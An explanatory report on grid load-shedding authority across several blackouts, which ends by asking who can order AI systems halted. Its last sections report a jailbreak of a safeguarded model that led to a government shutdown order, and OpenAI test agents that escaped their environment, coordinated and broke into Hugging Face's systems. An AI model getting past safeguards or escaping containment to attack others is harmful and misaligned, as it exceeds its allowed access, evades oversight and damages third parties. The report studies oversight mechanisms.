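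NERC dealt more directly with the lack of means to shed load by requiring FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of a directive from MISO or FirstEnergy's own operator. The company could use any combination of methods, such as automatic relays, manual switching or lower voltage. The regional council for the Northeast had already adopted ten-minute manual load shedding after the 1965 blackout. FirstEnergy had until June 30, 2004, to comply, and NERC would accept a different amount of load if an independent study supported it. According to *Power Blackout*, FERC's list of its actions after the 2003 blackout, the agency had ordered FirstEnergy in December 2003 to pay for that study. The task force wanted FirstEnergy to tell the affected communities about the plan and its possible consequences in advance.

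To improve awareness, NERC required both FirstEnergy and MISO to have software that could check at least every ten minutes whether the grid could withstand its next failure. It also required at least five days of emergency training, with realistic simulations, for the people who operate or monitor the grid in real time.

The task force also asked lawmakers and regulators to protect organizations and individual operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. It wanted officials to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of operator failure, because people might otherwise hesitate. The task force's account of the control rooms that afternoon describes no operator who considered shedding load and held back for fear of being sued, so this recommendation addressed a plausible risk more than a known cause of the blackout. An operator who had cut power to part of Cleveland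 at 15:30 would have had to justify a blackout on a calm summer afternoon, and if the cut had worked, few people would have believed that it had prevented a much worse one.

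## How did load-shedding orders work in Texas in February 2021?

In February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered 10,500 MW of cuts in 40 minutes, whereas nobody had ordered a cut in northern Ohio in 2003. The power companies carried out the cuts, and the grid survived. The cuts then grew to 20,000 MW and lasted almost three days in freezing weather, and the loss of power caused many of the storm's deaths. The order worked but much of the planning behind it failed, so Texas is both strong evidence for a central shutdown authority and a strong warning about relying on one.

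### The night of February 14

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues about the coming cold on January 28, and ERCOT told power companies on February 8 to prepare. On Sunday, February 14, it asked the public to save electricity. According to S&P Global, ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said officials had waited until then because such appeals work less well if they come too early. Demand hit its winter record at 8 p.m., and the power plants held up for about two more hours.

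Texas then lost about 6,000 MW of generation in three hours, more than half of it to freezing, according to the report on the storm that FERC wrote with NERC and the regional bodies. ERCOT turned first to customers who had agreed in advance to be cut off. It called on them for about 850 MW of cuts at 12:15 a.m. and got another 423 MW shortly after 1:11.

At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT declared its highest level of alert and ordered the first 1,000 MW of firm load to be shed. Frequency was then 59.944 Hz, barely outside the normal range. ERCOT acted because its reserves had dropped below the minimum of 1,430 MW. These reserves were the spare output and switchable demand it could use to stop a fall in frequency. With so little spare output, even small failures noticeably lowered the frequency. Two minutes earlier, a plant producing only 133 MW had tripped and pulled it down by 0.03 Hz.

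The first cut brought the frequency back to 60 Hz within six minutes, but more plants began failing at 1:35. Power Magazine lists some of them. Two gas units of nearly 500 MW each, at Wolf Hollow and Colorado Bend, went offline together. Another 355 MW at Wolf Hollow followed seconds later, and then several more plants, including the 428 MW Decker plant near Austin. Between 1:44 and 1:49, Texas lost 1,712 MW.

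| Time (a.m.) | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | First order: 1,000 MW | 59.944 | 64,256 |
| 1:26 | Frequency recovers | 60.001 | 63,840 |
| 1:45 | Second order: 1,000 MW, for a total of 2,000 | 59.820 | 62,690 |
| 1:50 | Third order: 3,000 MW, for a total of 5,000 | 59.496 | 61,469 |
| 1:54 | Frequency reaches its low | 59.304 | 61,590 |
| 1:55 | Fourth order: 3,500 MW, for a total of 8,500 | 59.306 | 61,583 |
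| 1:57 | Frequency is rising, but seven more generators start to fail | 59.689 | 60,454 |
| 2:02 | A fifth order, given at 2:00, adds 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 | above 60 | 58,197 |
| 2:09 | The cuts have more than made up for the failures | 60.094 | 54,775 |

The demand column shows a delay between ERCOT's orders and the drop in demand. ERCOT ordered 4,000 MW of cuts at 1:45 and 1:50, but by 1:55 demand had fallen by only about 1,100 MW. Most of the reduction came over the next 15 minutes. Because of this delay, an operator has to order cuts for the shortage it expects several minutes later, while plants are still failing. ERCOT's first two orders were too small for what followed, although at 1:20 nobody could have known how many plants would fail in the next half hour.

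The companies complied, and by 2:15 demand had dropped by 10,745 MW, slightly more than the total ordered, even though ERCOT had canceled its winter load-shedding drills because of the pandemic. By 2:30 ERCOT considered the grid stable and had told companies to reconnect 1,500 MW.

### Was the grid five minutes from collapse?

The claim that the grid was less than five minutes from collapse comes from ERCOT's February 24 account of that night. Generators had to tolerate nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, and four minutes and 23 seconds had passed, which left four minutes and 37 seconds. Community Impact used that margin in its headline, *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021).

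A blackout at nine minutes was likely but not certain. FERC estimates that about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was running, would have tripped, "potentially" blacking out the whole Texas grid. The automatic load-shedding relays had to be able to cut at least 25% of demand, or about 15,400 MW at the time, so they might not have closed the gap on their own.

The frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz at 1:55, with four minutes and 37 seconds left of the nine-minute limit. ERCOT issued its fourth order in that same minute, so the earlier orders probably caused most of the recovery. If ERCOT had stopped at 2,000 MW, the frequency might well have stayed below 59.4 Hz until the nine minutes ran out.

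In another way, the headline was too reassuring, because generators had to wait nine minutes before tripping only if the frequency stayed above 58.4 Hz. Below that level they could trip after 30 seconds, and below 58 Hz after two seconds. At 1:54 ERCOT had 1,044 MW of reserves, so the failure of one large plant could have pushed the frequency down sharply. The first block of relays would then have cut 5% of demand. That might have stopped the fall, or made the frequency overshoot and tripped more plants. FERC says only a detailed simulation could settle how far such a blackout would have spread. Relays did disconnect about 276 MW around the low point, because the frequency was so close to their 59.3 Hz setting.

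### Three days without power

The grid was stable at 2:30 a.m., but the shortage worsened as plants kept failing and demand rose when people woke up. During the day, ERCOT's orders reached 16,500 MW. By late afternoon it had eased them to about 14,000 MW and power was back for some 500,000 customers, according to S&P Global, but about 3.6 million Texas customers were still without it. (A customer is an account, which often serves a whole household.) By 7 p.m. the orders had climbed to 20,000 MW. ERCOT did not tell companies to reconnect the last of the load until just before midnight on February 17, about 70 hours after the first order.

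The neighboring grid operators cut power for much less time. The Southwest Power Pool needed a little over four hours of cuts in total, and MISO needed less than three for its southern region's power shortage. They lost many power plants too, but together they imported nearly 13,000 MW from the east, where the weather was milder. Texas has few links to other grids and could import only 1,220 MW. FERC notes that stronger links would have had a drawback, since power sent to Texas would probably have left less for the other two.

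More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC's report cites a July 2021 count of at least 210 deaths and connects most of them to the outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The dead included a mother and her seven-year-old daughter, who were poisoned by carbon monoxide, and a grandmother and three children, who died in a house fire while trying to keep warm with a wood-burning fireplace.

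Other services failed along with the power. More than 14 million people had to boil their water because pipes burst and water pressure dropped. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, which load-shedding plans normally protect.

Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the direct and indirect losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. They also made a much narrower estimate, of $4.3 billion, by multiplying the electricity that customers did not receive by an average value for it. Neither figure includes a monetary value for the deaths. The figures also don't measure the cost of ERCOT's decision to shed load, because the alternative was probably a statewide blackout with a slower recovery.

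### Why the outages did not rotate

Many people in Texas went without power for days while others nearby never lost it, although rolling blackouts are supposed to spread the hardship.

The main reason was that companies had too few circuits to rotate. Companies try to spare critical customers, and they must hold back the demand reserved for the automatic relays. They can manually cut only what remains, and ERCOT was ordering cuts of 14% to 28% of peak demand.

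Suppose a company has 100 equal circuits. It reserves 25 for the relays, and another 40 serve critical customers, which leaves 35 to rotate. (The 40 is an assumption, since the real share varies by company.) If ERCOT orders a 5% cut, five circuits must be off at any time, so each of the 35 is off for one hour in seven. If ERCOT orders a 28% cut, 28 of the 35 must be off, and each gets power for only one hour in five. If seven more circuits were protected, the remaining 28 would all have to stay off for as long as the order lasted.

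FERC found that all the load-shedding plans in the region assumed cuts much smaller than 20,000 MW. Some Texas companies ran so short of other circuits to cut that they manually cut circuits reserved for the automatic relays, and ERCOT several times told them to use the second of the three relay blocks. This gave them more load to cut but weakened the grid's last automatic defense. FERC accepts that companies may have to do this in an extreme emergency, but wants them to start with the third block, which acts at the lowest frequency and is the least likely to be needed.

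Ice brought down local power lines, causing outages that ERCOT had not ordered. Some customers also stayed without power after ERCOT's orders ended because crews had to repair damage or reconnect equipment by hand. The orders lasted less than four days, so they do not fully account for a four-day outage.

### How power cuts reduced the fuel supply

Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse, because they hit sites that supplied gas to power plants. The loop ran as follows:

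1. ERCOT ordered companies to cut load, and each company chose which circuits to switch off.
2. Some of those circuits supplied gas wells or processing plants, which slowed or stopped.
3. Less gas reached the power plants, and some of them cut their output or shut down.
4. The shortage of electricity grew, so ERCOT had to keep more customers disconnected.

The companies could have avoided much of this if they had known which circuits to spare. But a gas site counted as critical only if its owner applied to the local utility, and most of the production and processing sites that FERC surveyed were not listed as critical. This may be partly because the state's application form excluded "field services", a term that usually covers gas producers. ERCOT could not have caught the problem, because it ordered a total number of megawatts to be cut and did not choose the circuits. At least one gas producer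 had signed up some of its sites for a program that pays customers to be cut off in an emergency.

Gas pipelines were mostly unaffected by the power cuts, because many of their compressors run on gas and their main sites have backup power. Outside Texas, two utilities in the Southwest Power Pool's area avoided cutting power to gas sites that needed it. They phoned gas operators during the storm, and either left the sites' circuits on or checked that the sites had their own generators.

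Load shedding cut power to some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants, but this loop was not the main cause of the gas shortage. At the lowest point, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average. Across the whole region and the whole storm, FERC attributes 58% of the lost production to freezing and other direct effects of the weather, such as icy roads that kept crews from reaching wells. It attributes 23.5% to loss of power, though it gives 21.5% elsewhere in the same discussion. The power-loss share includes sites that lost power because ice had damaged a line, and FERC could not determine how much of it was due to load shedding.

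The timing also suggests that load shedding played a limited role in the fuel problems. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems during the storm, 60% had already gone offline or reduced output by February 14, before ERCOT ordered any firm load shed. Loss of power accounted for about 18% of the lost gas production in the 24 hours starting on the morning of February 14, and just under 22% on February 17, the worst day for production.

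FERC's figures for Texas power plants give a rough upper limit on how much load shedding worsened the shortage on February 15 by disrupting fuel supplies. Fuel problems of all kinds were keeping about 2,400 MW of capacity out of action at the start of the day and about 6,200 MW at the end. Even if load shedding had caused that entire increase, it would have added 3,800 MW to the shortage, less than a fifth of the 20,000 MW that companies shed that evening. Frozen equipment had put 27,500 MW out of action by then. The effect on fuel supplies may have done more harm later, since gas production did not reach its low until February 17, but it only made an already severe shortage somewhat worse.

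### What Texas changed

A freeze in February 2011 had also forced ERCOT to shed load. The federal report on that freeze recommended that companies review which gas sites needed protection from power cuts. It also recommended better insulation, wind breaks and training at power plants. After the 2021 storm, FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said that those recommendations "were not acted on", according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021).

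Since 2011, ERCOT and Texas RE, the regional enforcement body, had typically visited 75 to 80 generating units a year to check their winter preparations. But the recommendations were voluntary, and over 40% of the power plant companies surveyed in Texas and MISO's southern region told investigators they had not adopted specific ones. About 82% of the Texas companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the region, 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures that the unit was supposedly designed to withstand.

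The state's main response was Senate Bill 3, which took effect on June 8, 2021. It addresses the gas loop by requiring state officials to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power plants depend on. The state's utility regulator and its oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission, must write rules for designating gas sites as critical. A site can qualify only if it is prepared to operate in a weather emergency, which makes sense because supplying power to a frozen well does little good. The Railroad Commission had already changed its application form in March to make clear that gas producers could apply.

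The law also requires power plants, and gas sites on the map that directly serve them, to prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections. Utilities must explain load shedding to their customers. There must be at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. After a real event, the utility regulator must examine whether companies followed their plans.

In October 2021 the regulator gave power plants until December 1 to take specific steps, such as installing wind breaks, enclosing vulnerable sensors and testing their heating equipment every month in winter. But the rule only requires owners to use "best efforts" to keep their plants running and to fix whatever froze the previous winter. FERC estimates that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades from ice could have reduced the generating capacity affected by outages in Texas by 67%. Even with their low estimate of the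 damage, the Dallas Fed analysts calculated that prevention would be worth up to $430 million a year if such a storm came once a decade.

When a company adds a gas site's circuit to the protected list, it has fewer circuits to rotate, so the remaining customers spend longer without power. This is worthwhile if the site keeps a power plant running, because that reduces the total cut, but not if companies protect every gas site regardless of what it supplies. FERC therefore recommended protecting only sites whose loss would affect power plants, and called for further study of how to identify them. NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, now covers this problem nationally.

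Klass, Macey and colleagues (2024), in *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability*, count failures at gas-fired plants as a primary cause of the blackouts in both the February 2021 storm and another severe storm in December 2022. This suggests that the underlying weakness remained nearly two years later, but it is not a fair test of the federal reforms, because the first mandatory standards on preparing power plants for cold weather did not take effect until April 2023. It also provides little evidence about Texas's own rules, since the December blackouts were in other states.

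Klass and colleagues think that winter preparations alone will not solve the problem, because different bodies govern gas and electricity and none has jurisdiction over whether pipelines reliably deliver gas to power plants. They want Congress to give FERC more authority over the gas system. In 2021 the Railroad Commission did issue an emergency order that raised power plants' priority for gas to just below that of homes, hospitals and other essential users. The order took effect on February 12, more than two days before the first power cuts, but it could only change who received the gas that was still flowing.

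## When has a load-shedding order come late, gone wrong or been no help?

In Ohio in 2003 nobody ordered load shedding, and in Texas in 2021 the orders saved the grid but caused terrible harm. Other emergencies went wrong for different reasons. An order may come too late or be unnecessary, companies may carry out a sound order badly, and sometimes cutting load is the wrong remedy.

| Event | Who ordered cuts | Load cut or lost | Customers | Duration |
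|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, September 8, 2011 | Nobody | About 7,800 MW | 2.7 million | Up to 12 hours |
| California, August 14, 2020 | CAISO, the state's main grid operator | 1,000 MW | 492,000 | 15 to 150 minutes |
| California, August 15, 2020 | CAISO | About 500 MW | 321,000 | 8 to 90 minutes |
| Southeast, December 23–24, 2022 | Several balancing authorities, each for its own area | Over 5,000 MW | About 500,000 in the Carolinas alone | Nearly 8 hours in total in the Tennessee Valley |
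| Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025 | Nobody | About 31,500 MW | Everyone on the mainland grid | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| New Orleans area, May 25, 2025 | MISO | 458 MW by Entergy, plus cuts by Cleco | About 100,000 | Up to about 6 hours |

The figures for the Southwest and for Spain and Portugal are what the grid lost when it collapsed. The others are deliberate cuts.

### Too late: the Southwest in 2011

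At 3:27 p.m. on September 8, 2011, a high-voltage line in Arizona tripped. Eleven minutes later, San Diego, the Mexican grid in Baja California, and parts of Arizona and inland Southern California had no power. The region's reliability coordinator, then part of the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, issued no directives during those eleven minutes, according to the official inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012).

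The coordinator's operator saw the alarm and promptly called Arizona Public Service, the utility that ran the line. The utility's staff expected to restore the line within minutes, so the coordinator waited. But the alternating current at the line's two ends had drifted too far out of step for a safe reconnection, and the staff's screens did not show this.

Meanwhile, the line's power shifted to other routes, which began to fail one after another. Most of the power moved to five lines that entered San Diego from the north. CAISO saw that these were over their limit but believed it had 30 minutes to fix the problem, so it called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. But an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would disconnect all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, and no organization was watching that threshold. The scheme disconnected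 the lines less than 11 minutes after the first failure.

San Diego's utility estimated that it could have shed about 240 MW in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. Shedding that much might not have been enough. The inquiry equates the 8,000-amp threshold for separation with 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is roughly 620 amps. The lines were carrying about 8,700 amps in the last 19 seconds before the separation, so the cut would have left them at around 8,080, still slightly above the threshold. But the separation scheme acted more slowly on smaller overloads, so a first cut could have left time for another. FERC and NERC conclude only that earlier action might have prevented the separation, if operators had known about the threshold and had written procedures for shedding load as the current approached it.

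Automatic load shedding did not prevent the blackout in San Diego either. Once the scheme had separated the city from the north, San Diego and its remaining neighbors had far less generation than demand. Relays cut 3,080 MW of demand in San Diego and 512 MW in Baja California within about a second. But Mexican generators producing about 590 MW tripped at almost the same moment, which more than offset the cuts in Baja California. Frequency paused near 57.2 Hz, then fell below 57 Hz, where most of the remaining generators disconnected. The whole area had lost power 17 seconds after the separation.

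### Were California's cuts necessary?

On August 14, 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, CAISO ordered utilities to cut off customers so it could restore its reserves. Supply still matched demand at the time. The shift manager in the control room made the decision, according to RenewEconomy, an energy news site.

CAISO had to hold reserves equal to about 6% of demand so that the grid could survive the sudden loss of a major source such as the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), by CAISO and two state energy agencies, CPUC and CEC, explains how the reserves ran down. A power plant producing 475 MW failed just before 3 p.m. Solar output then fell toward evening, while air conditioners kept running. The rules let CAISO count some firm load as reserve if utilities could cut it within ten minutes, and it eventually counted 1,000 MW this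 way. But part of the reserve had to come from generators that were already running and could respond automatically. At 6:38 p.m. CAISO no longer had enough of this generator reserve, so it ordered two cuts of 500 MW each, which reduced demand and gave the generators spare output again. CAISO began restoring customers' power about an hour later.

The next day wind output dropped by 1,200 MW in an hour, and a gas plant unexpectedly reduced its output by 248 MW. CAISO ordered another load cut of about 500 MW. CMUA's *Electric Reliability* (2021), a brief from the association of California's publicly owned utilities, gives the customer counts and durations for both days.

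The second day's cut is more disputed. *Renewables Are Not to Blame for California's Rotating Blackouts*, by Messinger, then an engineering student, describes a New York Times report suggesting that the cut was overly cautious because CAISO had enough reserves to meet demand. Messinger replies that an operator must also watch where supply and demand are heading and protect the wider grid.

The reply is right that reserves cover a failure that has not happened yet, so having enough power for the moment does not show that the cut was a mistake. The case for cutting is especially strong for August 14, when wildfires threatened the Pacific DC Intertie, one of the large power lines whose loss the reserves were supposed to cover. August 15 is harder to judge because the main defense of the order comes from CAISO and state agencies that shared responsibility for the shortage, and Messinger notes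 that FERC did not open an independent investigation.

Even if both orders were correct, better planning might have made them unnecessary. In their letter to the governor, the CAISO, CPUC and CEC leaders acknowledged that many Californians had "unnecessarily endured" the outages. The state had planned for milder heat and had not secured enough power for the early evening, when solar output falls. Public appeals might also have reduced demand further. Messinger reports that on August 18 consumers responded to appeals by cutting demand by about 4,000 MW, four times as much as the August 14 blackouts cut. But CAISO had also appealed to the public for August 14, and people may have paid more attention after two days of blackouts.

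### Badly executed: the Southeast in 2022 and New Orleans in 2025

Winter Storm Elliott disabled power plants across the eastern United States in December 2022, just as demand for heating rose. Several balancing authorities in the Southeast ordered power cuts in their own areas, and the wider grid kept running. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, made the largest cut, shedding up to 3,000 MW.

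Duke Energy had more trouble reconnecting customers than cutting them off. Its blackouts affected about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems 'still likely'*. The software for rotating the outages malfunctioned, so staff had to reconnect some circuits by hand, and some customers went without power for longer than planned. Regulators in both states opened inquiries.

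The New Orleans order went wrong at an earlier stage, in its wording. On May 25, 2025, planned and unplanned outages had left southeast Louisiana short of local generation, and storm damage had closed a major line into the area. MISO's models showed that one more failure could push another line beyond 125% of its emergency rating. Enough power was available elsewhere, but the grid could not deliver it safely to New Orleans.

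Entergy, the local utility, reports in its *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) that MISO ordered it at 4:20 p.m. to shed 500 MW in the Slidell and New Orleans areas. The order named no substations, and another company, Cleco, controlled the load in Slidell. Entergy's usual software did not have 500 MW available to cut in New Orleans. Staff began switching off neighborhood circuits at 4:33, starting with the least critical customers, but had shed only 75 MW by 4:39. The transmission control room then took over and opened larger lines, which was much faster but meant Entergy could no longer spare individual critical circuits. MISO reported at 4:53 that the overload risk had fallen below its emergency threshold.

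By Entergy's account, that took 33 minutes, three more than its target. According to the local radio station KMEZ, MISO said it gave the order at 4:02, which would make it 51 minutes. MISO also told the New Orleans City Council that it had given the companies a 30-minute deadline, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025), but Entergy's report describes an order with no stated time limit.

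The duty to obey may have added to the confusion. Entergy's transmission staff passed MISO's instruction word for word to the people who would carry it out, because they believed the rules required this. They were also unsure whether they could question a vague order from their coordinator. Entergy now reads the standard as allowing questions and wants the regional enforcement body to confirm that reading. Entergy has also asked MISO to name specific substations, or at least clear boundaries, in future orders. MISO is better placed to choose them because its models cover more of the grid.

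Customers complained most about the lack of warning. Axios reports that the utilities had known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain. Entergy says it gave no warning because it expected to avoid cuts by rerouting power. MISO had agreed to that plan and said at 12:56 p.m. that the plan would solve the problem entirely. At 4:25 p.m., five minutes after ordering the cuts, MISO first told Entergy that the plan would not work. The expectation that rerouting would work explains why nobody announced a blackout in advance, but the utilities could have told the public that one was possible.

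The lack of notice also meant that some industrial customers were not cut off, though they had agreed to be cut off first in return for a discount. BIZ Magazine quotes Skrmetta, a Louisiana utility commissioner, asking why they should get the discount. Some of their contracts require advance notice, and Entergy now plans to call on these customers when it forecasts tight conditions.

In a message to customers in South Louisiana, Entergy admitted that it had not carried out the outage satisfactorily. In a later, more defensive report, it wrote that staff would take the same steps, with the same urgency, in the same circumstances. Both statements can be true, because staff may have responded reasonably to a bad instruction with inadequate tools.

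### The wrong remedy: Spain and Portugal in 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade site. That left no time for a manual order. Automatic relays cut load but could not stop the blackout, because it began with voltage that was too high.

Voltage is more local than frequency and depends heavily on reactive power. This is energy that alternating current moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields, and it is not delivered to customers. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long power line produces a fairly steady amount whenever it is switched on, but it also absorbs reactive power, and absorbs more as it carries more current.

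When operators cut off customers, the lines carry less current and absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rises. That would have helped in Ohio in 2003, where voltage was too low, but in Spain the same step would raise a voltage that was already dangerously high.

In the Spanish cascade, high voltage caused generators to disconnect for their own protection. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and tripped more generators. The loss of so much generation then lowered the frequency, and the relays cut load. This eased the power shortage but tended to raise the voltage further. Within seconds the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and its remaining alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

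When voltage is too high, operators have to absorb more reactive power before generators start to trip, for example by adjusting power plants or switching on large coils called shunt reactors. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel listed gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power among the causes, along with oscillations on the grid, rapid drops in generators' output and differences in how companies regulated voltage. Even unlimited authority to cut off customers would not have given a coordinator the right tool to lower the voltage.

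### How often has load shedding worked?

With Ohio in 2003 and the February 2021 storm, this makes seven emergencies. Operators ordered cuts in four of them (the 2021 storm, California, the Southeast and New Orleans), and the wider grid survived each time. In Ohio, the Southwest, and Spain and Portugal, nobody ordered cuts before the cascade, and the grid collapsed. The success rate is therefore four in seven for all the emergencies, or four in four counting only those with orders.

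Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often load shedding works, because these are famous cases and smaller orders that went smoothly attract fewer investigations. There seems to have been no load-shedding order on this scale in 2026. The US Energy Secretary did issue emergency orders to reduce the risk of blackouts, including one described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October order allows large electricity users to be told to switch to backup power if necessary.

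It is harder to know what would have happened without the cuts. The evidence that they helped is strongest for Texas, where frequency was already dangerously low and recovered as operators cut power to customers. In California and New Orleans, operators were guarding against a further failure that did not occur. Even MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation defending the New Orleans order, says only that cascading outages "may have resulted" without it.

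A cut can be sensible even if it usually turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose an operator can cut 1,000 MW for one hour, which means losing 1,000 megawatt-hours of supply. Without the cut, there is a 1 in 200 chance of a blackout that takes out 40,000 MW for ten hours, or 400,000 megawatt-hours. The expected loss from doing nothing is 400,000 / 200 = 2,000 megawatt-hours, twice the loss from the cut. The operator should therefore order the cut, although the grid would have survived without it in 199 cases out of 200.

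## Who can order an AI system halted today?

No government body has the standing power over AI companies that a reliability coordinator has over power companies. Several have narrower powers they can use to stop an AI system in some circumstances. In June 2026 the US government used one of these, its power over exports, and two of the world's most capable AI models went offline for everyone. A month later, AI agents from one company broke into another company's computers, and no government order helped stop them.

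### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak" (a way around the safeguards), according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute providers. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

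Accounts of the next day, Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down but no details of the threat. Anthropic did not take them down, and a written order from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m.

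Fable stayed available until almost 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending it a test message about once a minute, got a last reply at 9:57 and an error message at 9:59. By comparison, Texas power companies cut 10,500 MW in less than an hour. But the delay does not show how quickly Anthropic can switch off a model, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still arguing the company's case after learning that the order was coming.

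The order required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access, inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both versions from all customers, although the order did not require this. Its other models stayed online. Entergy made a similarly broad power cut in New Orleans in 2025 because it could not make a narrower one in time.

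### An export rule used as an off switch

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department can send one without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

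Both grounds stretched existing law. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law offered a plausible basis for the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which drew on the letter, calls its legal backing novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

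Anthropic complied but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that if such findings were generally grounds for a recall, essentially all new releases would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

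The government's supporters describe a more serious threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by doing either.

The public technical evidence favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested, some much weaker, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has not published a technical case of its own. The two sides also had no agreed measure of how dangerous a jailbreak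 is. ERCOT, by contrast, ordered its first cut in 2021 after its reserves fell below a fixed number of megawatts, so nobody had to argue about whether the situation was serious enough.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos again. Anthropic said the partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

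Load-shedding plans are meant to spare critical customers, but in this case the defenders of critical infrastructure lost access along with everyone else and waited two weeks to get it back.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

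The order named only one company's models, but it showed that the government can shut down a model with a letter, so other companies may comply when the government only asks. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. In late June, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request under voluntary agreements, though it protested.

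### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

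Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
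| July 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing which AI model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the models that ran them. OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

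During those days, an official with full authority to halt any AI system would not have known which company to call. The official could have ordered every frontier developer to search its records or suspend its security tests, which would have been slow or very disruptive. OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened, and it later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators also had the authority to act but did not know they needed to.

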